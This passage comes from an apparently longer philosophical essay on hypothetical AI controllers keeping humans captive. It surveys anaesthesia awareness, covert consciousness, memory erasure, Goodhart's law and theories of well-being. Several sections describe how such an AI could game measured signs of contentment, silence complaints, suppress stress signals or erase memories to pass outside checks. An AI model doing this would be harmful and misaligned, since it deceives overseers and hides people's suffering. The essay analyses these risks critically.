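If the Far Out Initiative is right about development, a controller could not give Cameron's condition to people who were already alive when it took over, only to their descendants. For those already alive, it might be able to turn off pain sensation instead. *CRISPR*, a 2025 review for anaesthetists, describes an experiment in which researchers used a form of gene editing to turn down the SCN9A gene in living mice. This reduced pain in three different tests without affecting the animals' movement. But the treatment acts on the nerves that detect injury, so a person who lost all pain this way might be more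 like the British girl than like Cameron.

### Control without threats of pain

If a controller found a safe way to stop its captives from minding pain, it would help people with cancer or worn joints, but it would not make anyone obey. Direct control through reward pulses or redirected wants gives people a reason or an urge to act, while removing the unpleasantness of pain would only take away a reason the controller had been using.

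A treatment that only partly worked could lead to worse injuries. In the earlier example of a task that sometimes fails through bad luck, the controller had to punish each failure with at least 6.67 units of pain. If a treatment made every injury a quarter as unpleasant, the controller would have to inflict an injury that would normally cause 26.7 units. The worker would suffer as much as before and be far more badly injured. If the treatment worked completely, no amount of pain would be enough, and a controller that still wanted obedience would have to threaten or offer something else.

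A controller could still make many other threats. Someone who does not mind pain may still be afraid of losing a hand, dying or being alone, and the controller could threaten to hurt a friend who does feel pain. Some of these threats might not work on Berthier's patients, who ignored verbal threats, but those patients also seemed unable to look after themselves.

Captivity can make people miserable in other ways, even without threats. Faunalytics' *Pain-Free Animals* objects to Shriver's proposal on the ground that animals also suffer mentally. Shriver is unsure how much of this mental suffering would remain. Researchers have linked the cingulate to anxiety, depression and the hurt of rejection, so changing it might relieve those as well. If the change relieved only pain, a captive could still grieve for the dead, be bored for years and want to go home.

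## How suffering can continue unseen

Grief and boredom are hard to see, and some of the methods a controller might use would remove the signs of much worse suffering. Drugs can stop a person from moving or from forming memories without ending the experience, and a brain injury can leave someone conscious but unable to respond. Doctors have often failed to recognise these conditions in their patients.

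### Awake and paralysed

Curare is a plant poison that South American hunters put on their darts. It blocks the junctions between nerves and muscles, so the victim goes limp, but it has almost no effect on the brain. Victorian physiologists used it to keep animals still during experiments, and many people assumed it also dulled pain. *Making the anaesthetised animal into a boundary object*, a study of Britain's 1875 Royal Commission on vivisection, describes the evidence against this assumption. The French physiologist Claude Bernard had shown that a frog's limb still reacted to pricking if he kept the poison out of it. He also cited people who had survived curare poisoning and reported being conscious throughout. A critic named Hoggan called curare a "sham" anaesthetic and accused experimenters of preferring it because it saved them from having an assistant give ether or chloroform continuously.

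A British law of 1876 banned the use of curare as an anaesthetic, but doubts about its effects continued. *What We Owe to Experiments on Animals* (1904) quotes a professor who believed that laboratory doses did abolish sensation. *Curare* (1916) reports receiving only two useful replies to its many inquiries about the question.

Doctors later made the same mistake with people. *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain* (Dennett, 1978) recounts that in the 1940s some doctors used purified curare as a general anaesthetic for major surgery. The patients lay still, but afterwards complained bitterly that they had felt every cut. Their doctors did not believe them, perhaps because most of the patients were infants and small children. Other doctors accepted the truth only after a colleague took curare himself in an elaborate test and confirmed what the patients had said.

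Anaesthetists still use drugs that work like curare to prevent muscle spasms during surgery, but combine them with drugs that cause unconsciousness. Occasionally the anaesthetic fails while the paralysis continues. A Canadian patient named Donna woke on the operating table, heard the surgeon ask for a scalpel and felt the first incision. She tried to cry so that somebody would notice, but could not produce tears. More than ten years later, she still had nightmares about it.

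*Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* (Pandit, 2025) summarises the largest study of accidental awareness under anaesthesia, a national audit in the United Kingdom. Patients reported it after about 1 in 8,000 operations with a paralysing drug and 1 in 136,000 without one. Only patients who had received a paralysing drug suffered psychological trauma. They found the paralysis more distressing than the pain because pain was familiar, whereas being unable to move was new to them and felt like entombment.

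Pandit thinks paralysis may wake the brain. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it keeps a copy and compares it with the sensations that come back. If nothing moves, the mismatch rouses the cortex, which sends stronger commands that also fail. He concedes that he devised this explanation after the fact and that it does not yet make a testable prediction. But if he is right, a controller that paralysed people to keep them still would both hide their suffering and add to it.

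A brain monitor might not reveal that a paralysed person is awake. One common type turns the brain's electrical activity into a score, and anaesthetists generally treat scores between 40 and 60 as suitable for surgery. When researchers paralysed volunteers who were fully awake, some scores fell as low as 44. It would be better to let the person communicate. Dennett notes that electrodes could detect activity in a paralysed patient's motor nerves and turn it into a signal.

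### Answers that patients forget

Many anaesthetic drugs also block memory, so doctors who question patients after surgery miss whatever the patients experienced and forgot. The isolated forearm technique, which the anaesthetist Michael Tunstall introduced in the 1970s, lets doctors question patients during surgery. Before giving the paralysing drug, they inflate a cuff around one upper arm to keep the drug out of the forearm. The patient can still move that hand, so the doctors ask them to squeeze with it.

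In *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017), Sanders, Gaskell and colleagues asked 260 patients at six sites to squeeze a hand just after doctors had put a breathing tube down their throats. Twelve patients (4.6%) did. The researchers then asked those twelve to squeeze again if they were in pain, and five did. None of the 253 patients they questioned after surgery remembered anything.

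A later study tested 338 people aged 18 to 40 under general anaesthesia at ten hospitals. About one in ten responded to commands, and nearly half of these indicated they were in pain. According to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia 1 in 10 people may be conscious* (2022), nobody remembered the commands, though one person clearly recalled the surgery. Patients who received anaesthetic continuously before the breathing tube went in were less likely to respond than those who received a single dose.

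*Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*, a review from August 2026, gives a much higher figure from a pooled analysis of 22 studies, in which 393 of 1,131 patients (34.8%) responded at some point. Many responded later in the anaesthetic, whereas the two newer studies tested people only around the time the tube was inserted. In some forearm trials, anaesthetists also kept the dose deliberately low, so the pooled figure is a poor guide to routine surgery.

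Anaesthetists disagree about whether a patient who squeezes a hand on command under anaesthesia is conscious. In a 2015 debate with Russell and Wang, Pandit argued that anaesthesia produces a range of mental states, and that someone who responds may still be impaired enough for surgery to proceed. He noted that these patients answer commands but almost never move the free hand to raise the alarm, as a person in agony presumably would. Russell and Wang replied that the technique restricts how patients can respond, and that it is safest to treat any response as a sign of consciousness.

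Pandit has since pointed out that lightly anaesthetised patients without any paralysis often jerk or grimace when the surgeon cuts, but in two studies with 300 such patients, nobody obeyed a spoken command. He infers that paralysing most of the body rouses the brain, so the forearm technique may partly create the awareness it detects. If he is right, people who have ordinary surgery under complete paralysis would be roused even more.

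The answers about pain are harder to dismiss. A confused patient might squeeze at any request, but seven of the twelve who responded to Sanders's team did not squeeze when asked about pain. Some of the seven may have slipped back into unconsciousness, but the five who squeezed were probably answering the question. Nobody knows how bad their pain was. Bodily signs of stress would have been an unreliable substitute for asking. Half of the responders showed such signs, compared with 2.4% of the other patients. A doctor who relied on these signs would have missed six responders and, because there were far more of the other patients, raised about six false alarms.

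Future drugs might separate memory from consciousness more cleanly. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, another review from August 2026, describes mice that lack one component of a GABA receptor. The anaesthetic etomidate sedated them as much as it sedated ordinary mice but did not impair their memory. If different receptors cause the two effects, a chemist might be able to design a drug that blocks memory in someone who stays awake.

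### Conscious patients who cannot respond

In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues asked a woman in a brain scanner to imagine playing tennis. Her doctors had diagnosed a vegetative state, in which a person wakes and sleeps but shows no awareness. Yet her brain activity looked the same as that of healthy volunteers given the same task. Researchers call this cognitive motor dissociation, or covert consciousness.

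*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) looked for the condition in 353 adults with severe brain injuries, using data that six centres had collected since 2006. Examiners first used a standard bedside test to see whether each patient could follow a command. Within a week of that test, researchers gave the patient a mental task, such as imagining opening and closing a hand, and recorded brain activity with a scanner, electrodes on the scalp or both. The patient had to keep up the task for several minutes, so random activity was unlikely to be mistaken for a response.

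Of the 241 patients who followed no commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) performed the mental task. But some of the 241 had already shown slight signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. Of the 140 whom the examiners had classed as unconscious, 28 (20%) performed the task.

These percentages may not apply to patients elsewhere, because the centres recruited whoever was available and their rates ranged from 2% to 45%. The tests also missed many conscious people. Of 112 patients who followed commands at the bedside, only 43 (38%) showed a response in their brain recordings. *Can she hear me?* (Hawkins, 2026) describes a patient who failed a similar test and later recovered enough to report that she had understood the task and tried to do it. More testing might find more cases, since 36 of the 79 unresponsive patients who had both kinds of recording showed covert consciousness,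 compared with 24 of the 162 who had only one.

Hawkins, who specialises in palliative care for neurological patients, also reviews what happens to unresponsive patients who pass tests for covert consciousness. In one study, a year after the injury, these patients were over four times as likely as other unresponsive patients to be able to manage without a carer for at least eight hours a day. But about 60% of patients with covert consciousness never recover partial independence. Many professional societies now recommend routine testing.

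Following a command shows that a patient can understand speech and concentrate, but not how the patient feels. Hawkins argues that unresponsive patients may be frightened or anxious as well as in pain, and that they cannot distract themselves as other people do. She therefore wants doctors to presume that such patients are conscious and to consider pain relief even when a scan finds no sign of consciousness. Severe paralysis does not always make people miserable, though. In a survey by Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues (2011), 47 of 65 people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but can move little except their eyes, described themselves as happy. But they could communicate with their families, which covertly conscious patients usually cannot do.

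An AI could presumably test every unresponsive captive for consciousness often and with better equipment. Passing would be strong evidence that a captive was conscious, but failing would be only weak evidence that the captive was not.

### Whether forgotten suffering counts

In his essay, Dennett imagines doctors giving the patients who took curare a second drug that has no effect during the operation and then erases all memory of it. The patients would feel every cut, be unable to protest, and wake up with no complaints. Dennett thinks most people would reject this mixture as a substitute for anaesthesia, even if it were cheaper and safer.

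Medical practice has sometimes come close to hiding suffering by impairing the patient's memory of it. An anaesthesiologist told Dennett that when staff thought a patient might have been awake, they sometimes gave scopolamine, which impairs memory, "to get us off the hook". A trainee who watched colonoscopies on sedated patients described one who writhed and screamed throughout, but afterwards laughed and told the doctor he must have slept through it.

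Dennett argues that ordinary anaesthetics do not work like his mixture, because they suppress the reticular formation, the part of the brainstem that arouses the cortex. Signals from an injury still reach the cortex but die out before the brain can recognise them as pain. He also discusses a theory that anaesthesia may make the brain forget each moment as it passes, so that the pain never registers. On that theory, "a pain not recognized is no pain at all". Even if the theory is right, it does not excuse the mixture, because patients given it would recognise their pain for hours before they forgot it. Sanders's patients also kept the question about pain in mind long enough to answer it.

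The doctor in Philosophy Now's *Iatrogenic Torture* defended incomplete pain relief by arguing that "if you don't remember it, it didn't happen". The writer replied that people presumably remember nothing after they die, so by this reasoning no pain in anyone's life would matter.

A better defence of forgetting is that memories of an operation can cause nightmares and a dread of further surgery that last much longer than the operation itself. Salis and Brenna (2022), in *Ethics of Amnestics and Analgesics*, define harm as a lasting fall in wellbeing below what a reasonable person would accept. By that definition, a brief pain that left no trace might not be a harm, although they think doctors still have an ethical reason to relieve it. Sanders has said there is no evidence that patients who respond and then forget later develop psychological problems. When he surveyed the public, most people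 thought forgetting did not make such awareness acceptable, but a surprisingly large minority thought it did.

This defence shows that forgetting can prevent further suffering, but not that the original suffering was harmless. Someone who dies under torture has no later life for the pain to spoil, yet hardly anyone would say the torture did not matter.

Savulescu's *Why philosophy is important to medical ethics* retells a thought experiment by Derek Parfit. A patient needs an operation without anaesthetic and will take a drug afterwards to forget it. The patient wakes up in hospital and learns that they either had a very long operation yesterday or will have a much shorter one later today. Most people in this position would hope they had already had the long operation, because it would be over. But they would probably feel the same if they could remember it, and a week earlier they would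 have chosen the short one. Their preference comes from the pain being in the past, so it isn't evidence that forgotten pain doesn't count.

The balance also changes when the pain is repeated. Suppose an operation causes 10 units of suffering while it lasts and 30 more through later nightmares. Forgetting the operation would prevent the 30 but not the 10, and a patient might reasonably accept that in an emergency. But a controller that hurt a captive for an hour every day and erased the memory every night would cause 3,650 hours of pain in ten years, while the captive sincerely reported every morning that nothing had happened.

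The erasure might not be complete. Salis and Brenna note that drugs that block conscious memories do not necessarily block implicit ones, which can affect behaviour without the person knowing why. In the 1960s, a South African researcher had staff act out an emergency while ten dental patients were under anaesthesia. Without hypnosis, the patients later remembered nothing. Under hypnosis, four accurately repeated what the staff had said, four had vague memories, and many became too anxious to continue. Hypnosis can also create false memories, so this is weak evidence that the staged emergency had a lasting effect on the patients.

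A controller that relied on threats would have little use for erasing captives' memories, because captives who forgot every punishment would have less reason to fear the next one. Erasure would be more useful to a controller whose outside buyer paid it to keep humans free of pain and checked by interviewing them.

### When a controller aims at the sign

Mink, the imaginary chatbot that forced people to express delight, didn't care how they felt. An AI whose makers wanted humans to be happy might treat them no better if the makers told it to maximise something they could measure, such as smiles, calm or reported satisfaction. This would be an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people try to use them for control.

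Quiet is normally evidence of contentment because distressed people tend to make noise. Suppose that 50 of a controller's 100 captives are content and 50 are distressed. At first, 45 of the content captives and 5 of the distressed ones are quiet, so 90% of quiet captives are content. The controller then gives everyone who makes noise a drug that silences them without changing how they feel. This doubles the controller's score, the number of quiet captives, from 50 to 100. Still only 50 are content, so a quiet captive is now no more likely to be content than one picked at random.

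Suffering can continue unseen even if the controller doesn't intend it. If the controller tries a thousand treatments and keeps those that quieten people with the fewest resources, some will relieve distress and others will only prevent complaints. The controller can't tell which is which from its measurements. Treatments that only prevent complaints will often need fewer resources, because a pill might silence a captive who would need company and more freedom to be content.

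Measuring several signs at once would help, because a drug that stopped complaints might leave a racing heart. But Salis and Brenna point out that doctors could in principle treat the body's responses to pain one by one, with beta-blockers for high blood pressure and insulin for high blood sugar. A controller whose target included those responses would have a reason to suppress them, and then they, like complaints, would stop being good evidence of suffering.

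Evidence of how people feel stays reliable longer if the controller does not try to improve the results. A controller that wanted to know how people felt could pause their treatment, interview them, and never reward or punish anyone for an answer. It could also let them refuse the treatment without penalty and count how many did. Pausing would not work for surgery or genetic changes. Free choices can also mislead, since the rats that flinched at the electrified rod kept going back to it.

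| Evidence of how someone feels | What would make it worthless |
|---|---|
| What the person reports | Punishing complaints; erasing the memory before asking; paralysis; a drug or implant that lifts mood only during the interview |
| How the person behaves | Paralysis; heavy sedation; a brain injury that prevents responses; direct stimulation of the muscles used to smile |
| Physiology, such as heart rate or brain activity | Drugs that suppress the body's stress responses; paralysis, for some brain monitors; stimulation that changes the recorded signal without changing the feeling |
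| What the person chooses when free to refuse | Stimulation or drugs that create wanting without liking; drug dependence; erasing the memory of what the option was like |

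## Whether a contented, controlled life is a bad one

Even if a controller's captives passed all these checks and nothing in their lives felt bad, they might still have a degraded existence, depending on what makes a life go well for the person living it. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) sorted the answers into three kinds. Hedonists think the best life for someone is the happiest one. Desire theorists think it is the one that best fulfils the person's desires. Objective-list theorists think certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them.

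Four imagined captives bring out the differences:

- The blissful captive has an electrode that produces intense pleasure all day. The pleasure is real, not just an urge for the next pulse.
- The blank captive takes a drug that keeps them awake, calm and almost empty of thought.
- The willing servant repairs pumps. The controller has altered the servant's brain to want this work above everything else, and the servant finds it satisfying.
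- The threatened captive repairs the same pumps to avoid punishment. This captive's mind is unaltered, and they hate the controller, joke with friends and hope to escape.

Only the threatened captive ever feels anything bad.

### What the three theories imply

The hedonist Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures and pains by their intensity and duration. By that measure, the blissful captive may have one of the best lives anyone has ever had, and the willing servant also does well if the work is pleasant. The blank captive's life is worth about nothing, and the threatened captive's is good or bad depending on whether the evenings with friends outweigh the dread.

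Many people find this way of counting too crude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes a standard objection in which people choose between eighty years of fulfilling human life and the life of a barely sentient oyster, which feels only faint pleasure but can live as long as the chooser likes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the human enjoys 10 units of pleasure a day and the oyster 1. After 800 years the oyster has had as much pleasure as the human, and after that it has had more. The blank captive is much like the oyster if being calm is slightly pleasant, and a controller with good enough medicine might keep someone in that state for centuries. Some hedonists accept that the longer life would be better.

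John Stuart Mill tried to avoid this result by arguing that some pleasures are better in kind than others, and that people who have experienced both can tell which are better. The pleasure of reading Shakespeare would then count for more than any amount of electrode pleasure. But if reading is better because it is nobler, not because it is more pleasant, then something besides pleasure makes a life go well, and Mill has arguably stopped being a hedonist.

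Desire theories became popular partly because economists can observe what people choose more easily than how they feel. Their main weakness here is that a controller can manufacture desires. Parfit imagined a drug that makes a person wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose. Taking the dose brings no pleasure, going without it hurts, and the supply is free and unlimited. If every fulfilled desire makes a life better, the addict's life improves each morning, which hardly anyone believes. On this view, a controller could improve its captives' lives even more by giving them an intense desire to blink, which they would fulfil more than ten thousand times a day.

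Desire theorists can reply that desires about how a whole life goes matter more, and most people don't want to be addicts or servants. But a controller that can make someone want to repair pumps might also make them want to do it for life. Desire theorists can also reply that only informed desires count. A monk who has lived in a monastery since early childhood may choose to stay because he doesn't know what it is like to be a gardener or a cook, so his choice is poor evidence that staying is best for him.

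However, the willing servant might still want to serve after learning about other lives. The philosopher John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers think that counting grass would be the best life for her. If they are right, a controller that altered the servant thoroughly enough would have given the servant a very good life.

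The answer changes if we count the desires that the servant had before the alteration. The essay *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* imagines a pill that would make a happy person abandon their goals, career and loved ones but feel more satisfied over their lifetime. It argues that taking the pill could be worse for someone who prefers to keep their present attachments. Similarly, an engineer who wanted to raise her children and write music before she was altered may have lost a great deal, even if she no longer cares about either. But this reasoning does not apply to someone whom the controller designed to want service from the beginning, because that person never had other desires to lose.

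Earlier desires matter for the other captives as well. If the blissful captive still wants to see their family, that desire goes unfulfilled however pleasant the electrode makes the day. The blank captive now wants almost nothing, so they have few desires to fulfil or frustrate. The threatened captive wants to go home and is prevented every day. A desire theorist who counted only present desires might therefore rank the threatened captive last of the four.

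Objective-list theorists usually count friendship and knowledge as good for people, and some add autonomy, which means directing one's own life after reflection. Perfectionism, a branch of objective-list theory, holds that these things are good because they develop human nature. The blissful captive has pleasure but very little else on the list. The threatened captive has friends, understands the situation and still has their own values, though pain and confinement count heavily against this life. The willing servant has skill and achievement, and perhaps real friendships with other servants, but not much autonomy.

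Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, describes people rather like this servant. They serve ants, and killing an anteater gives them "a deep sense of satisfaction" and matters more to them than their own safety. When the ants start dying of a disease, the humans are not especially troubled, and they don't know what to do because they have never studied disease. Conitzer uses the story to discuss how people might direct a superintelligent AI, not to judge whether the humans live well. But an objective-list theorist could say that they have lost their curiosity about the world, and that this is an important loss even though none of them misses it.

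Critics call this kind of judgement elitist because it implies that something can be good for people who neither want nor enjoy it. One response is a hybrid theory, in which the items on the list benefit a person only if that person wants or enjoys them. On this theory, a controller could not improve the blank captive's life by filling the cell with books. The servant's skill would benefit the servant, who takes satisfaction in it. The blissful captive's pleasure would do less good because it is not pleasure in anything worthwhile.

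| | Hedonism | Desire theories | Objective-list theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blissful captive | Excellent | Good if present desires are all that count; poor if earlier ones do too | Pleasure, but very little else |
| Blank captive | About zero, or slightly good if calm is pleasant | About zero; bad if earlier desires count | Almost nothing good |
| Willing servant | Good if the work is pleasant | Very good by present desires; doubtful by earlier ones | Skill, achievement and perhaps friendship, but little autonomy |
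| Threatened captive | Good or bad, depending on the balance | Poor, since the strongest desires fail | Friendship, understanding and their own values, but pain and no freedom |

The theories disagree mainly about the blissful captive and the willing servant. On all of them, the blank captive's life contains almost nothing good, so sedating people for life would at best replace a bad life with an empty one. Pain also makes the threatened captive's life worse on all of them, because people dislike it and want it to stop, and most objective lists include it as an evil.

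### Nozick's experience machine

In 1974, Nozick described a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel. While plugged in, they would believe it was really happening. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake, because people want to do things, not only feel as if they are doing them. In his 1989 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes, people choose whether to plug in for life. Friendly aliens provide machines for everyone, so nobody has to stay behind to look after others.

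Most people say they would not plug into Nozick's experience machine, although everyone should if only feelings mattered. Philosophers have often concluded that contact with reality must be good for people in itself. The blissful captive would then be missing something important. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, lists more than two dozen authors who stated or implied that the thought experiment refutes hedonism or every theory on which only mental states matter.

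But people may refuse to enter the machine because of status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are. To test this, Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and to say whether they wanted to leave. In one version, where their real life was in a maximum-security prison, only three of 24 (13%) chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this figure as evidence of status quo bias without mentioning the prison. The students may have preferred a pleasant illusion to prison.

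Students in another version learned only that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, and 59% chose to stay in the machine. In a similar test with a broader group, Basil Smith (2011) found that 71% chose to stay. These results are better evidence that people dislike leaving whatever life they have. For kept humans, though, the prison version is more relevant, since a captive who unplugged might wake up in a cell.

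Weijers gave first-year students several versions of the choice between reality and the machine. Of those who read Nozick's original version, 84% (66 of 79) preferred reality. He then tried to remove the biases step by step. In his fairest version, students advised a stranger who had already spent half his life in the machine, and 55% thought the stranger should choose the machine. Of the rise of about 40 percentage points in support for the machine, about 16 came from ruling out irrelevant worries, 12 from choosing for a stranger, and 12 from giving the stranger a past in the machine. Status quo bias therefore seems to explain part of the usual reaction but not all of it. Weijers concluded that his fairest version gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter.

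People may also care more about each other than about reality. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) surveyed Americans online, and 42% of 140 thought it best for themselves to accept a permanent place in an experience machine. He told another 101 people that their friends and family had all accepted machines of their own and would no longer be in contact, and 68% of them chose the machine. If a controller isolated people first, they might choose stimulation because they had lost their friends and family, and their choice would not show that such a life was as good as the one they had before.

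Kept humans also differ from Nozick's volunteers because someone controls them. In *The Matrix*, machines enslave people and feed them a false world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the film therefore brings in a separate wish not to be exploited. Nozick's aliens want nothing from anyone, so a person might accept a machine from them and still object to living in one owned by a jailer.

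Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill that makes people feel much better without changing what they perceive, which is closer to what an electrode or a drug would do. 53% of people chose the pill, compared with 29% who chose the machine. A blissful captive could likewise see the cell accurately and still be delighted in it. The captive's feelings wouldn't suit the situation, but people seem to worry less about that than about living in an illusion.

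Roger Crisp and Eden Lin ask which of two lives is better when they feel exactly the same but only one is real, rather than whether people would plug in. In a study by Richard Rowland, more than 90% of people chose the real life, but he did not let them answer that the two were equally good. Even someone who is 99% sure that only feelings matter loses nothing by choosing the real life, and gains if reality matters too. The choice therefore does not show how much pleasure it would be worth giving up for a real life.

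*Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But other real people use Second Life, so this example fits Weijers's idea about relationships at least as well as the idea that reality is unimportant.

### Learning to be content

A controller might not need an electrode to make captives content, because people often adjust to bad conditions without one. The political theorist Jon Elster illustrated this with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Ingrid Robeyns explains that for Elster this happens unconsciously, to relieve the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. A captive who stopped wanting to go home after ten years might have adjusted in the same way.

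The economist Amartya Sen worried more about how such adjustment distorts measures of welfare. Someone who is hungry, ill and homeless may score highly for happiness after learning to "take pleasure in small mercies", and a government that relied on the score would see no reason to help. Sen's point also applies to desire theories, because people who have learned to want very little can easily get what they want.

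Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. After a government programme taught them about health and their right to better conditions, they became much less content and began demanding clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They also kept themselves and their food cleaner. They were happy with the improvements and would not have chosen to go back.

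Their earlier contentment is hard to read as a sign that all was well. But these women could petition a local government, whereas nobody would answer a petition from kept humans. Nussbaum also quotes a story by Rabindranath Tagore in which a wife thinks that a woman who cannot change the rules of her life may hurt less if she doesn't notice they are unjust. Teaching captives to resent conditions they could never change might make them unhappy for nothing, at least on a hedonist's view.

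The willing servant does not fit Elster's account well, because the controller changed the servant's desires directly and the servant did not gradually give anything up. The philosopher Serene Khader's definition fits better. She calls a preference adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and would not have formed in good conditions. The servant's desire probably meets the last two criteria. It meets the first if the servant skips meals or ignores injuries to get to a pump, but perhaps not if the servant eats well, rests and has friends.

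Critics object that discounting what people say they want is paternalistic. IEA's *Amartya Sen as paternalist* makes this objection from a classical liberal position, which treats people's choices as a reasonable guide to what they value. Khader warns that outsiders may mistake a lack of options for a state of mind, overlook a sensible trade-off, or fail to recognise flourishing in an unfamiliar culture. As an example of the first mistake, a captive who makes the best of a cell may know that a house would be better. Robeyns accepts that adaptive preferences are real but cites another researcher's judgement that the evidence for them is limited.

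Nussbaum replies that she wants to give people real opportunities, which they can then decline. She also argues that tradition and intimidation can weaken people's desire for liberty, so someone who refuses to criticise existing desires may end up protecting whoever shaped those desires. This argument is especially strong against a controller, because liberals defend people's choices from interference, and a controller that installed a choice has already interfered.

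The objection is stronger against someone who comes to rescue the captives. Suppose the controller fell and its willing servants begged their liberators to leave the implants on. Unlocking the doors and describing other ways to live would not override anyone's wishes. Switching off the implants by force would change people's minds without their consent, as the controller had done, although it might restore desires that the servants would be glad to have back. As a compromise, the liberators could let the servants try a few weeks without the implants, but some servants would have to be persuaded.

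### Engineered happiness

The philosopher David Pearce has argued since *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) that we should use biotechnology to abolish suffering. In the interview *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On* (Pearce and Joy, 2025), he imagines parents choosing genes that raise their children's normal mood. Bad news would still feel worse than good news, but both would feel better than anything does today. People would therefore still respond to events, and Pearce thinks they could keep their values and relationships. He cites Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who rarely feels pain or anxiety, as an example of someone with an unusually high normal mood.

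Pearce has neither the blissful captive nor the blank one in mind. His essay *Wirehead Hedonism* calls Huxley's soma a misleading picture of a happy future because it props up a "static, philistine, loveless society". He also finds the rat that presses a lever for brain stimulation until it dies a misleading picture of that future. *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (Pearce, 2019) suggests that people are unmoved by the idea of turning everything into undifferentiated bliss partly because they would not survive the process as themselves.

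*Wirehead Hedonism* claims that stimulating the brain's pleasure centres never becomes boring, but the evidence is mostly that animals and people keep pressing levers to get the stimulation. This might show only that they want it, not that they enjoy it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also want a happy future, but their idea of one is less focused on feeling. In *Losing the Future*, another online supplement to their book, they write that humans, given the choice, would probably want a complex happiness tied to what happens to them, not "a drugged-out stupor". They imagine an AI that values only pleasure and fills the galaxies with the smallest brains that can feel it, each at maximum pleasure forever. They think this would probably be a tragedy compared with a future of people who care about one another, live full lives and don't just repeat the same things. Their view is close to an objective-list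 one, on which the blissful captive would have a small part of a good life.

Pearce, Yudkowsky and Soares would probably agree that a stupefied captive is much worse off than a happy, active and free person. They disagree mainly about suffering. Pearce gives preventing it absolute priority over happiness, and would reject an immense, joyful city if its happiness depended on tormenting one child. Yudkowsky and Soares worry most about a future with nobody in it, or nobody who is happy.

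Pearce is mostly describing people who want to feel better and are free to do something about it, so it would be unfair to treat him as a defender of captivity. *Wirehead Hedonism* asks who would have the right to force suffering on those who wanted to be rid of it. But he also says in the interview that "archaic humans should be reprogrammed or retired", and he does not explain what would happen to those who refused. A controller could use the same techniques without asking anyone, and Pearce's argument that raising people's moods leaves their values intact would not apply if the controller changed their values too.

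### Compared with extinction

The alternative to captivity might be that no humans exist at all. Negative utilitarians, who think that the only moral aim is to minimise suffering, would then consider painless captivity and painless extinction equally good, since neither contains any suffering. Many people regard this as a reason to reject the theory. In *Negative utilitarianism*, Smart (1958) imagined a ruler who could destroy humanity painlessly. The theory implies that the ruler ought to do it, because it would prevent all future suffering, but most people would think it wicked. Smart's 1989 essay of the same title argues that relieving misery deserves priority as a rule of thumb for public policy but is not the whole of morality.

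Pearce is a negative utilitarian who uses happiness to break ties. He would therefore prefer blissful captivity to extinction if neither involved any suffering, but he would have no such reason to prefer blank captivity. He says an AI that ended all life would fit traditional negative utilitarianism, though he neither expects nor proposes this.

These ties hold only if it is certain that nobody is suffering. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a controller keeps 1,000 people, and there is a 1% chance that its method has failed unnoticed and each of them suffers 5 units a day. The expected suffering is 0.01 × 1,000 × 5 = 50 units a day. A negative utilitarian would then prefer painless extinction, which involves no suffering. If the method otherwise gives each person 10 units of pleasure a day, a hedonist would weigh the 50 units of suffering against 0.99 × 1,000 × 10 = 9,900 units of pleasure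 and strongly prefer captivity. But if the method normally leaves people blank, there is no pleasure to outweigh the expected suffering, and the hedonist would prefer extinction too.

Other people rank painless captivity above extinction because it preserves more than pleasure. Willing servants may have friendships and skills that an objective-list theorist values, even if their lives are much worse than free ones. Yudkowsky and Soares call a universe of tiny, delighted brains a tragedy because they are comparing it with a much richer future, and they do not say that it would be worse than an empty universe. Captivity, unlike extinction, might also end some day. That is less likely if the controller has removed everyone's wish to leave, since the captives would not try to escape and might resist being freed.

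If the controller causes extinction by killing people, it takes away whatever good was left in their lives, which could be a lot for the blissful captive and almost nothing for the blank one. If it only prevents them from having children, the people who would have been born never exist, so they lose nothing. Someone could therefore think that a controller should keep its present captives alive but let them be the last generation.

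A third group might rank painless captivity below extinction. Some objective-list theorists think certain things are bad for people in themselves, not just because something good is missing. If servitude and deception are bad in this way, enough of them could make a pleasant life worse than no life. People might also judge captivity by what they wanted before their capture. Greenblatt's death toll includes people who would consider their rewiring about as bad as death, and some would no doubt consider it worse. The philosopher David Benatar argues that existing is always bad overall for anyone who can be better or worse off, so he could rank captivity below extinction without showing that it is worse than ordinary life.

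A threatened captive who suffered severely enough would also be worse off than if they did not exist, on any of the three main theories. But the controller has not altered this captive's mind, so somebody could find out what they really thought by asking whether they wanted to go on living. The willing servant would presumably want to go on living, at least to look after the pumps.

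## Whether altering a mind wrongs a person more than hurting them

A controller could wrong its servants by altering their brains, even if it gave them pleasant lives. Hurting them until they obeyed would also wrong them. Philosophers have seldom compared the two directly, but they have argued for years about a similar choice in criminal justice: whether courts may give offenders drugs or brain stimulation instead of prison or alongside it.

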